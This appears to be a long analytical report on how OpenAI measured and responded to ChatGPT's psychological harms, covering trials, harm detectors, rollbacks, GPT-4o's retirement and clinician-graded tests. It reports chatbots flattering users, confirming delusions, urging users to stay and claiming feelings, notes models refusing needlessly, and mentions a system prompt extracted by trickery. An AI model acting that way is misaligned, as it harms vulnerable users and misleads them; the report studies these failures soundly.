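In November 2024, Phang and colleagues used a pop-up on ChatGPT's website to give an 11-question survey to users of its Advanced Voice Mode, and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and the rest came from randomly selected voice users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

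The people who called the chatbot a friend also triggered the project's classifiers more often, for example by expressing affection or seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but it comes from only about 400 users who answered the survey and conversed mostly in English, the only language the researchers analysed. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed people in the middle of a delusion.

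*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the project's other main part, a four-week trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice) and one of three tasks (discussing personal topics, impersonal topics, or anything they liked). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. If people who were having a bad time were more likely to drop out, the results understate the harm.

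On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The clearest pattern was by amount of use. The researchers adjusted for each person's age, gender, starting score and assigned version and task, and found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day did worse on all four measures:

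| Measure | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with other people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

However, the trial could provide some evidence about ordinary loneliness but almost none about the crises in the news. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. Allan Brooks used it for 300 hours in about three weeks, or around 14 hours a day. OpenAI also later estimated that 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 would be expected to include less than one such person.

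Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although these advantages faded at high levels of use. But the engaging voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If a version harms people by keeping them talking, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out that harm. Staff evaluating an update should therefore first compare everyone who got each version, without adjusting for time. This would have been especially important for HH, because HH brought users back more often.

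The safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe harm. The critics had reasonable doubts about what the study could prove, but a break reminder takes little effort to add and is easy to reverse, and OpenAI could have tested it by showing it to a random half of heavy users.

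### Why heavy use and loneliness may feed each other

The trial assigned people a version and a task at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The link between time and loneliness could therefore run in either direction. A lonely person may talk to ChatGPT more because they have nobody else to talk to, then become lonelier because they spend less time with friends, and so use it even more. Something else, such as a divorce in the second week, could also increase both loneliness and use. Adjusting for loneliness scores at the start of the month would not remove that effect.

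There is evidence that distress leads people to use chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice. In the trial, people who socialized less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was very weak (−0.09). Longer use correlated more strongly with a decline in socializing (−0.22).

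These two results suggest a vicious circle, in which isolated people use ChatGPT more and become more isolated. But Phang and colleagues also found that people who started with little social contact tended to have more by the end. This may be regression to the mean. An unusually low score is often partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to average. This would happen even if ChatGPT had no effect, and it could hide a harm to the same people.

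The project also showed how observational data can mislead a company about cause. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content between three and ten times as often as text conversations did. But when the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional, and the text model itself triggered the classifiers more than either voice did. Most likely, people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice.

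To learn how heavy use affects users, a company would have to vary the amount of use at random, for instance with break reminders. OpenAI now shows such reminders to teenagers. In October 2026 it reported that users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. But many long chats would have ended in the next five minutes anyway. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rate in similar conversations where ChatGPT had randomly withheld the reminder.

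### Separating an update from everything else

The simplest way to judge an update is to compare the rate of distress before and after it, but at least four other things could have changed that rate in 2025.

ChatGPT grew from about 400 million weekly users early in 2025 to 800 million in October. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed constant, their number would still have doubled. Measuring the share instead of the total solves only part of this problem, because new users may differ from existing ones. Raicu noted that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. If a detector misses more cases in languages other than English, the measured rate could fall as these users arrive, even if the true rate stays the same.

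Existing illness, diagnosed or not, is another possible explanation. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61 percent of such cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Some of them might have become ill that year even without a chatbot.

Memory features can change at the same time as the model, as they did in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Publicity can affect detectors as well as the number of reports, because worried users may ask the chatbot whether they are losing their minds.

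Random assignment deals with nearly all of this. Before releasing an update to everyone, a company gives it to a randomly chosen group and keeps another group on the old version for several weeks. Undiagnosed illness is about equally common in both groups, and both read the same news. Suppose the rate rises from 0.07 to 0.12 percent on the new version and from 0.07 to 0.085 percent on the old one. The update then accounts for about 0.035 percentage points of the rise on the new version, and other events in those weeks account for the remaining 0.015.

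OpenAI released GG to paying users first, and they probably use ChatGPT more than free users do, so the staggered release could not replace random assignment. If paying users had shown more distress than free users in early April, OpenAI could not have told whether GG was the reason.

To separate the effect of a new model from that of new memory, staff need to compare four groups of users: old model with old memory, old model with new memory, new model with old memory, and new model with new memory. If the harm rates were 0.07, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.14 percent, only the last group would show a large increase. Four groups need twice as many users as two groups of the same size, and measuring the combined effect precisely takes even more.

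Follow-up has to last long enough for the harm to develop. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that single-session tests miss harms that build up through repeated small nudges, such as growing reliance or entrenched beliefs. Companies rarely see what happened to a user after a conversation, so they would have to ask users again later. Keeping some users on the old version for two months would give such harms time to appear. This could begin as an ordinary A/B test and continue after the release.

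Even in a randomized test, some ways of counting would give the wrong answer:

- A man who is taken to hospital stops using ChatGPT, so he drops out of the next week's active users. An update that made people ill enough to leave could appear to lower the rate. Staff should count everyone they assigned to each version, including those who disappeared, and try to find out why they left.
- If an update brings people back five days a week instead of three, the detector has more messages to misread. Phang and colleagues acknowledged a similar bias towards false positives in long conversations, because they counted a conversation as positive if any one message in it was.
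- A classifier that reads the chatbot's replies may react to a change in tone. If a warmer style lowered its specificity from 99 to 98.9 percent, the corrected estimate would more than double even if no user were any worse. Clinicians should therefore check flagged samples from both versions, without knowing which is which.

Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and opt into any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one looking for psychological harm. Companies already run A/B tests to find out which version people prefer, and users in those tests face the same risk whether or not the company also counts signs of distress. But once staff suspect that one version is dangerous, they can't justify keeping people on it just to get a more precise answer. They should agree before the test starts on the rate of distress signs at which they will stop it.

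When a company has already released an update to everyone, a rollback can provide weaker evidence of whether the update caused a harm. If a detector had been running during HH's brief release, OpenAI could have looked for a sharp rise and fall in the harm's daily rate. A slow harm would be harder to see, because a delusion that began under HH could easily continue after the rollback.

### Detecting risky behaviour instead of harm

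Staff can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring what the model does instead of what happens to users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2026, is based on this distinction. Harm, such as growing dependence, depends on a user's circumstances and often develops outside the conversation, so a company's records may not contain it. The paper defines risk as chatbot behaviour that could plausibly lead to harm, and anyone can observe that behaviour in a reply.

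They chose eight such behaviours. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human past, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks users to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as a substitute for other people, promises to agree with users regardless of the evidence, or helps invade someone's privacy.

The researchers had language models produce and label about 47,000 replies, and a person checked some of the labels. They then built a "cascade" of two detectors. A statistical model that takes little compute screens every reply and passes the suspicious ones to a large language model, which makes the final decision. On test replies labelled by a person, 86 percent of the cascade's flags were correct and it found 76 percent of the real examples, averaged across the eight behaviours. In a sample of conversations with Replika, the companion app, about 76 percent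 of the flags were correct.

They also ran the cascade on two collections that had no labels for these behaviours. It flagged 14.9 percent of 6,237 chatbot replies from conversations linked to delusions. On about 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of more ordinary conversations, the screening step cut the large model's workload by 97 percent. The paper reports that the cascade flagged 1.5 percent of the WildChat replies and the large model alone flagged 0.4 percent. These two rates may have been swapped, because the cascade keeps only flags that the large model confirms and so should not flag more than the large model does alone. Either way, flags were far rarer than in the conversations linked to delusions.

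Risky replies also came in clusters. In the delusional conversations, once the chatbot had shown one of the behaviours, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to repeat it in its next reply. Because a single affectionate sentence means little, the researchers suggest tracking such clusters over time.

But the clusters could appear even if conversations don't get worse as they go on. Suppose a chatbot claims to be conscious in a random half of its replies in one conversation out of five, and never in the other four. The overall rate is 10 percent, but after one such claim the chance of another in the next reply is 50 percent, five times the overall rate, even though the claims don't become more frequent as the conversation continues. To detect a spiral, staff would have to check whether the behaviour becomes more frequent within the same conversation.

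These detectors work well for comparing two versions of a model, because risky replies are much more common than psychosis. If a behaviour appears in 1 percent of replies, staff can detect a doubling with about 2,300 replies from each version, each from a different conversation. They could run that test in an afternoon, before any user has seen the update. A rise would be a reason to investigate, but staff could not use it to work out how many people the update would hurt.

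The list also has a serious gap, since none of the eight behaviours covers telling a user that his ideas are brilliant. The closest is promising unconditional agreement, but ChatGPT could agree with everything Brooks wrote for three weeks without making that promise. A company using these detectors would need to add detectors for flattery and for endorsing false beliefs.

Nobody has yet established which patterns of risky replies predict harm, and the Microsoft researchers say that doing so will take separate studies over time. A company could start by recruiting volunteers who let it run the detectors on their conversations and answer questions about their sleep, beliefs and relationships every few weeks. It should keep sending the questions to volunteers who stop using the chatbot.

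## Deciding whether to hold, patch or withdraw a model

Measuring a rare harm can take weeks, and a company often has to decide what to do about a model before it has the results. How much evidence it should wait for depends largely on how much damage the remedy could do. Staff can add a sentence to the system prompt one day and delete it the next. But withdrawing a model that people have used every day for a year upsets them, even if the company restores it within a week.

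The table below compares the main remedies. The speeds for changing the system prompt and rolling back come from OpenAI's response in April 2025, and the others are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Immediate | Users wait longer for improvements | Unease among expert testers, or a worse score on a behaviour test |
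| Change the system prompt | Hours | May hide the fault without removing it, or alter unrelated answers | A few examples that staff can reproduce |
| Roll back | About a day | Loses improvements, and the older version may have the same fault | A jump in reports or warning signs after the update |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | May introduce new faults while the old ones continue | A fault that staff can measure, so that they can tell when it has gone |
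| Route some conversations to another model | Days, once a router exists | Users don't get the model they chose, and the router misses cases | Tests showing that the other model handles those conversations better |
| Retire the model | Days to months | Disrupts people's work and attachments | Good evidence that the replacement is safer and that milder remedies are not enough |

A delay needs the least evidence because it can prevent a harm entirely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding an update for a week deprives users of 1 unit of benefit, and that a serious fault would do 20 units of harm before anyone noticed. If *p* is the probability that a tester's concern is right, the delay avoids an expected harm of 20*p*, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 5 percent. But staff have to use the week to look for the fault, or they will release the same faulty version afterward.

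Changing the system prompt is the fastest remedy after a release, but its success is weak evidence of the cause. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the instructions from before and after OpenAI's fix. The old ones told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new ones told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison first thought the "vibe" line was the cause, but OpenAI later confirmed that it wasn't. He had the text only because someone had tricked ChatGPT into revealing it, and he wished OpenAI would publish its system prompts as Anthropic does. Publishing them would also let outsiders see when a company has patched a model.

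Retraining can remove the fault itself, but about 100 days passed between the rollback and the release of GPT-5. A company that retrains therefore usually needs another remedy in the meantime.

Routing can protect some users without taking a popular model away from everyone. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Turley confirmed later that month that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a chat. False alarms matter less for routing than for counting cases, because most people whose conversations are moved by mistake only get a slower or cooler reply. But the router may miss people who need the switch and don't seem distressed, such as a man who is cheerful about his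 theory of the universe.

Routing also costs money, because reasoning models need more computing power. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing some questions from free and Go plan users to these models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. It concerned complicated questions rather than sensitive ones, but a company that relies on routing for safety should make sure nobody can switch it off to cut costs.

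### Choosing an earlier version to restore

The obvious version to restore is the last one, because it is recent and ready to run. In April 2025 that was GG, which Altman had just called too sycophantic. OpenAI could have chosen more carefully in three steps:

1. Find the earliest credible reports of the harm and look for a version from before them. Most of the strange emails of March 2025 probably predated GG, so even the January version was suspect.
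2. Run the same test on every stored version. OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy, but users had just posted dozens of suitable prompts. One had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and HH replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Staff could have put a hundred such questions to each version and rated the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
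3. List what users would lose with each version, and look for ways to preserve it. If an older version had proved less sycophantic, OpenAI could have made it the default and still offered GG to people who wanted help with code.

This only works if the company has kept the old versions, and outsiders also need them to check the company's choice. OpenAI gives developers fixed, dated copies of some models, but Wu found that the newest dated copy of GPT-4o is from November 2024. OpenAI had planned to release one with GG's improvements but never did, and in February 2026 it also removed the undated version that tracked the one in ChatGPT.

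### OpenAI's release rules after April 2025

When OpenAI explained its mistake on 2 May 2025, it also changed its rules for approving releases. Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability or personality can block the launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If this rule had applied in April, the Model Behavior team's unease could have been enough to stop HH.

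OpenAI also promised to give expert trials more weight, improve its A/B tests and measure how well models follow the Model Spec. For some updates it planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try the model first and give feedback. The company said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The post does not say who gives the approval, how serious a concern must be or who can overrule it. Read literally, the rule might let one uneasy tester stop any release, but a manager in a hurry could also dismiss almost any objection as too vague. A company could make the rule workable by having testers write down their objections before they see the A/B results, so that a model's popularity can't sway them. The person approving the launch would then have to answer each objection in writing.

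Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI follows these rules, because a version it holds back may leave no public trace. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) republished a Wall Street Journal report that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. This shows that OpenAI still sometimes put speed ahead of staff objections, but the report doesn't link those objections to safety or behaviour, so it isn't evidence that the company broke its rules.

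OpenAI's rules also cover only launches, although bringing back an old model can be just as risky. The company brought one back three months after adopting the rules.

### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and most users immediately lost access to the old model. OpenAI considered GPT-5 less sycophantic and safer for people in distress. The launch demonstration included a eulogy for GPT-4o, but some users truly grieved its loss. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told Altman GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

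Lai studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts using one hashtag, so they can't show what most users wanted.

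Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Posts that complained of lost choice used more language about rights, but both measures came from searching the same posts for set phrases. Someone who complains of losing a choice is likely to mention a right to choose, so the link is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the users' grievance was real, and OpenAI could easily have avoided it by giving notice.

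The protests may mean that GPT-4o gave people something valuable that GPT-5 did not, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting them as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Both interpretations may be right about different people. A company could learn more by asking protesting users how they were sleeping, working and getting on with their families than by counting posts.

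In September, OpenAI compromised by letting subscribers keep GPT-4o while routing their sensitive conversations to another model. This gave subscribers time to adapt, but it left them with a model that the company considered less safe and protected them only when the router detected a problem.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and better creative help, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes demand look smaller than it was. Most users could not choose GPT-4o without paying, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, and 0.1 percent could still mean about 800,000 people if it refers to all of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they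 found the model's successor cold.

When OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it did not mention sycophancy, delusions or any other danger from the model. If safety was the reason, OpenAI had waited six months after releasing a safer replacement, and if it wasn't, subscribers had a stronger case for keeping a product they liked.

OpenAI has since given paying users a longer transition. When it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in May 2026, it let them keep the previous default for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A grace period is a sensible way to handle a change of style, but if the old model is harming people, the harm can continue for another three months.

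### Code Orange and the pressure to grow

OpenAI uses colour codes to focus its staff on an urgent problem. Under a "code red", employees drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). In spring 2025 the company declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more resources to the problem.

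In October 2025, Turley declared another Code Orange, this time about growth. He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

Five percent was a modest target for a product whose weekly users had doubled that year. The target also didn't directly reward long conversations, since someone who asks for one recipe a day counts the same as someone who talks for 14 hours. That makes it compatible with OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which said the company's goal was not to hold people's attention. But HH had also brought people back more often, and now the head of ChatGPT was treating the safer model's weaker appeal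 as an emergency. Staff who wanted to make it less agreeable would still have had to argue against a company goal.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December Altman declared a code red over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Such signals include the ratings and preferences that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They had also increased its daily use so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

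OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. After the April rollback, it had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Feedback used this way needn't produce another HH. However, The Decoder cited a report by The Information that engagement measures were taking precedence in post-training. Altman told staff in February 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to CNA's *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports*.

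### Advisers and the dispute over adult mode

By then OpenAI had more people who could recognize a psychological harm. It had hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, and in October it announced a council of outside specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Individual members had already helped word the messages that tell parents when a teenager may be in distress. The council meets regularly to advise on sensitive conversations and safeguards, but it has no veto. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

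Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, citing WIRED, reported that Andrea Vallone, a safety researcher who had helped shape how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis, would leave OpenAI at the end of 2025. Gizmodo connected her departure with the conflict between growth and safety but did not report that this was why she left.

In October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would allow erotic conversations for adults. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of the council's response. In January 2026 the council met OpenAI's representatives and learned that the company was going ahead despite members' earlier reservations. People familiar with the meeting said the members were furious and unanimously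 opposed, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

The council's fear about children was supported by the error rate of OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages, which at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the error could have given about 12 million of them access as adults. OpenAI said the system performed about as well as others in the industry and could never be perfect. OpenAI's staff had also listed compulsive use, overreliance and the crowding out of real relationships among the risks.

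OpenAI officials who supported the feature also said they weren't comfortable banning sexual content for adults, and some staff worried that the reasons for blocking it resembled those once used to suppress LGBT topics. The company planned to allow only erotic text, not images, voice or video, and to monitor long-term effects. Altman had also suggested that the feature would probably increase growth and revenue.

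OpenAI postponed adult mode twice. In late March 2026 it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The company wanted to first research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described other obstacles. Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios, some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and investors questioned risking the company's reputation for a small gain.

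The council's objections did not stop the project in January, though they may have contributed to the decision in March. The Next Web wrote that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The advisers also had an unusually good chance to influence the decision because, unlike an ordinary update that makes a model slightly more flattering, the feature had a name, a planned launch and plenty of publicity.

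Other companies have set limits by age. Meta allows romantic role play with its chatbot but told the Journal that the feature isn't available to accounts registered to minors. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, barred teenagers from open-ended chats after the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company. Such limits keep a product available to adults, but they depend on how reliably the company checks ages and the model follows the restrictions. In tests by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, Meta's chatbot and xAI's Grok sometimes sent sexual content to teenagers.

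Outside testers can also ask a company to withdraw a product. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* called on OpenAI to stop marketing its new teen version and to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe service.

### Users' choice and a safety veto

One argument for letting users decide is that they know more about their own lives than a company does. In August 2025 one of the protesters wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Companies can also be too cautious. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it acknowledged that its newer models sometimes refused unnecessarily or sounded preachy. On this view, usage is evidence of value. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

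This argument works best when users can see what they are choosing. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's jokes or emoji can judge the effect and switch. But if the chatbot has convinced a man that he is a genius, he will prefer the version that agrees with him and come back every day. His choice and his usage are then results of the harm, and his family, who chose nothing, may suffer from it too.

A company can let users choose a model's style without allowing any version to confirm a delusion. ChatGPT now has settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so users can adjust its style without the company bringing back GPT-4o. Staff need to test each setting, because a model that is careful by default might flatter users when they turn up the enthusiasm.

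The case for a safety veto is that executives can see a model's effect on usage more easily than its harms. At OpenAI, internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily use, and staff heard about it in company-wide meetings. Evidence of psychological harm comes later and is less certain, so it usually won't stop a launch planned for next week unless someone has the power to block it. But people would blame the holder of a veto for every harm and rarely for a delayed improvement, which would push that person to block too much.

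A temporary veto would reduce this problem by letting the head of safety hold any update for two weeks while staff test a specific concern. Only the chief executive could release the update sooner, and would have to give written reasons. With such a rule in April 2025, OpenAI would at least have a record of who approved HH and why.

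## Checking that a fix works

A company that has patched or retrained a model needs to check whether the model's replies have improved. It also has to keep checking, because the next update could bring the fault back. In April 2025 OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it. By October it had tests for three kinds of psychological harm and was using them to judge an update.

### Turning a harm into a routine test

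OpenAI described its process in five steps: define the harm, begin to measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or the product, and measure again. For the man with the theory of the universe, building the test might go like this:

1. Staff define the harm as something a grader can see in a reply, such as the model confirming a grand belief without evidence.
2. Clinicians help write a guide to good and bad replies. Suppose the man writes that he hasn't slept for three days and wants to email every physics department tonight. A bad reply calls the theory historic and offers to draft the email. A good one tells him plainly that the theory is unproven, asks about his sleep and suggests showing it to someone he trusts first. A reply with nothing but a crisis line number might also be bad, since he would probably feel dismissed and ignore it.
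3. Staff collect hard cases, ideally based on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. They should add some ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about cosmology, to catch a model that has started treating every odd idea as an illness.
4. The model answers all the cases, and graders compare its replies with the guide. With a thousand cases and many versions to test, the grader is usually another language model, so clinicians should check a sample of its verdicts.
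5. Staff run the test before every release and decide in advance what score would stop one.

OpenAI uses its guides both to train the model and to track its performance. This is efficient, but if a guide contains a mistake, the model will learn it and score well for repeating it. The company therefore also needs judgements from clinicians who are free to disagree with the guide.

### The update of October 2025

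On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed to the work, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways:

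| Area | Automated test: August version | Automated test: October version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Fewer faulty replies than the August version in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations, and the clinicians reviewed about 1,800 replies. All three methods showed an improvement, but its size varied. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39 percent, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first GPT-5. The clinicians probably applied stricter standards than the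 automated grader or saw different conversations.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety documentation, suggests that the grader's standard was fairly low. It gives nearly the same scores for psychosis and emotional reliance, but describes them as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so an unhelpful reply could still pass.

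The addendum also shows why staff should rerun their other tests after a fix. The October version did better in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content and slightly worse on extremism. On a set of 4,000 factual questions, its rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent. Safer replies to people in crisis are worth that small increase, but OpenAI would not have found it from the mental health tests.

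### How far the clinicians agreed

When two clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI called this "fair". Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, which researchers often correct for with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each clinician rated half the replies as undesirable, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each rated only a fifth as undesirable, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI published only the raw agreement percentages, so outsiders can't tell which range is closer to the actual kappa.

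Clinicians might reasonably disagree about whether to contradict a delusion at once or first ask the frightened person what is happening. A rise from 92 to 94 percent on an automated test may therefore mean only that the model has moved closer to one side of such a disagreement. Staff could group these cases separately and read each reply.

### Why scores on hard cases are not rates of harm

OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models had answered badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million conversations show signs of psychosis and 5 percent of them are as hard as the test. If the model fails in 8 percent of the hard ones and 0.5 percent of the rest, the count is:

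- hard conversations: 50,000 × 8% = 4,000 failures
- other conversations: 950,000 × 0.5% = 4,750 failures

The overall failure rate is about 0.9 percent, far below 8 percent. But more than half of the failures come from conversations easier than anything in the test, so staff also need to check a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI estimated the change in real traffic but published only the relative reduction. A 65 percent reduction could still leave many bad replies, depending on how many there were before.

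Choosing cases that an old model failed also makes its replacement look better by comparison. Imagine two models that each fail on a random tenth of cases. If staff build a test entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will score close to zero and the second about 90 percent, although they are equally safe. This effect may have exaggerated the rise from 27 to 92 percent, but it can't explain all of it, because the clinicians and the real traffic also showed an improvement.

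Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original transcripts, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had selected harmful conversations, so even the same model was likely to do better on a second attempt. Their rerun also lacked the system prompts and memory of the original chats, which may have made the original replies worse. A company checking a fix should therefore compare the new model with a fresh run of the old one under the same conditions.

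### Long conversations and safety summaries

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so three weeks of grand claims become a pattern for it to continue. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time. Later models can take in far more, which lets them stay consistent over weeks, including about a delusion.

In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models on long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that the latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable. But the next month, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reported that the performance of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations, according to Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*. They had tested the chatbots with messages from imaginary teenagers in distress.

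Warning signs can also be spread across separate chats. Someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that life isn't worth living and on Thursday, in a new chat, ask an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced *safety summaries* for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then withhold dangerous details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long it should matter.

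OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one chat. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

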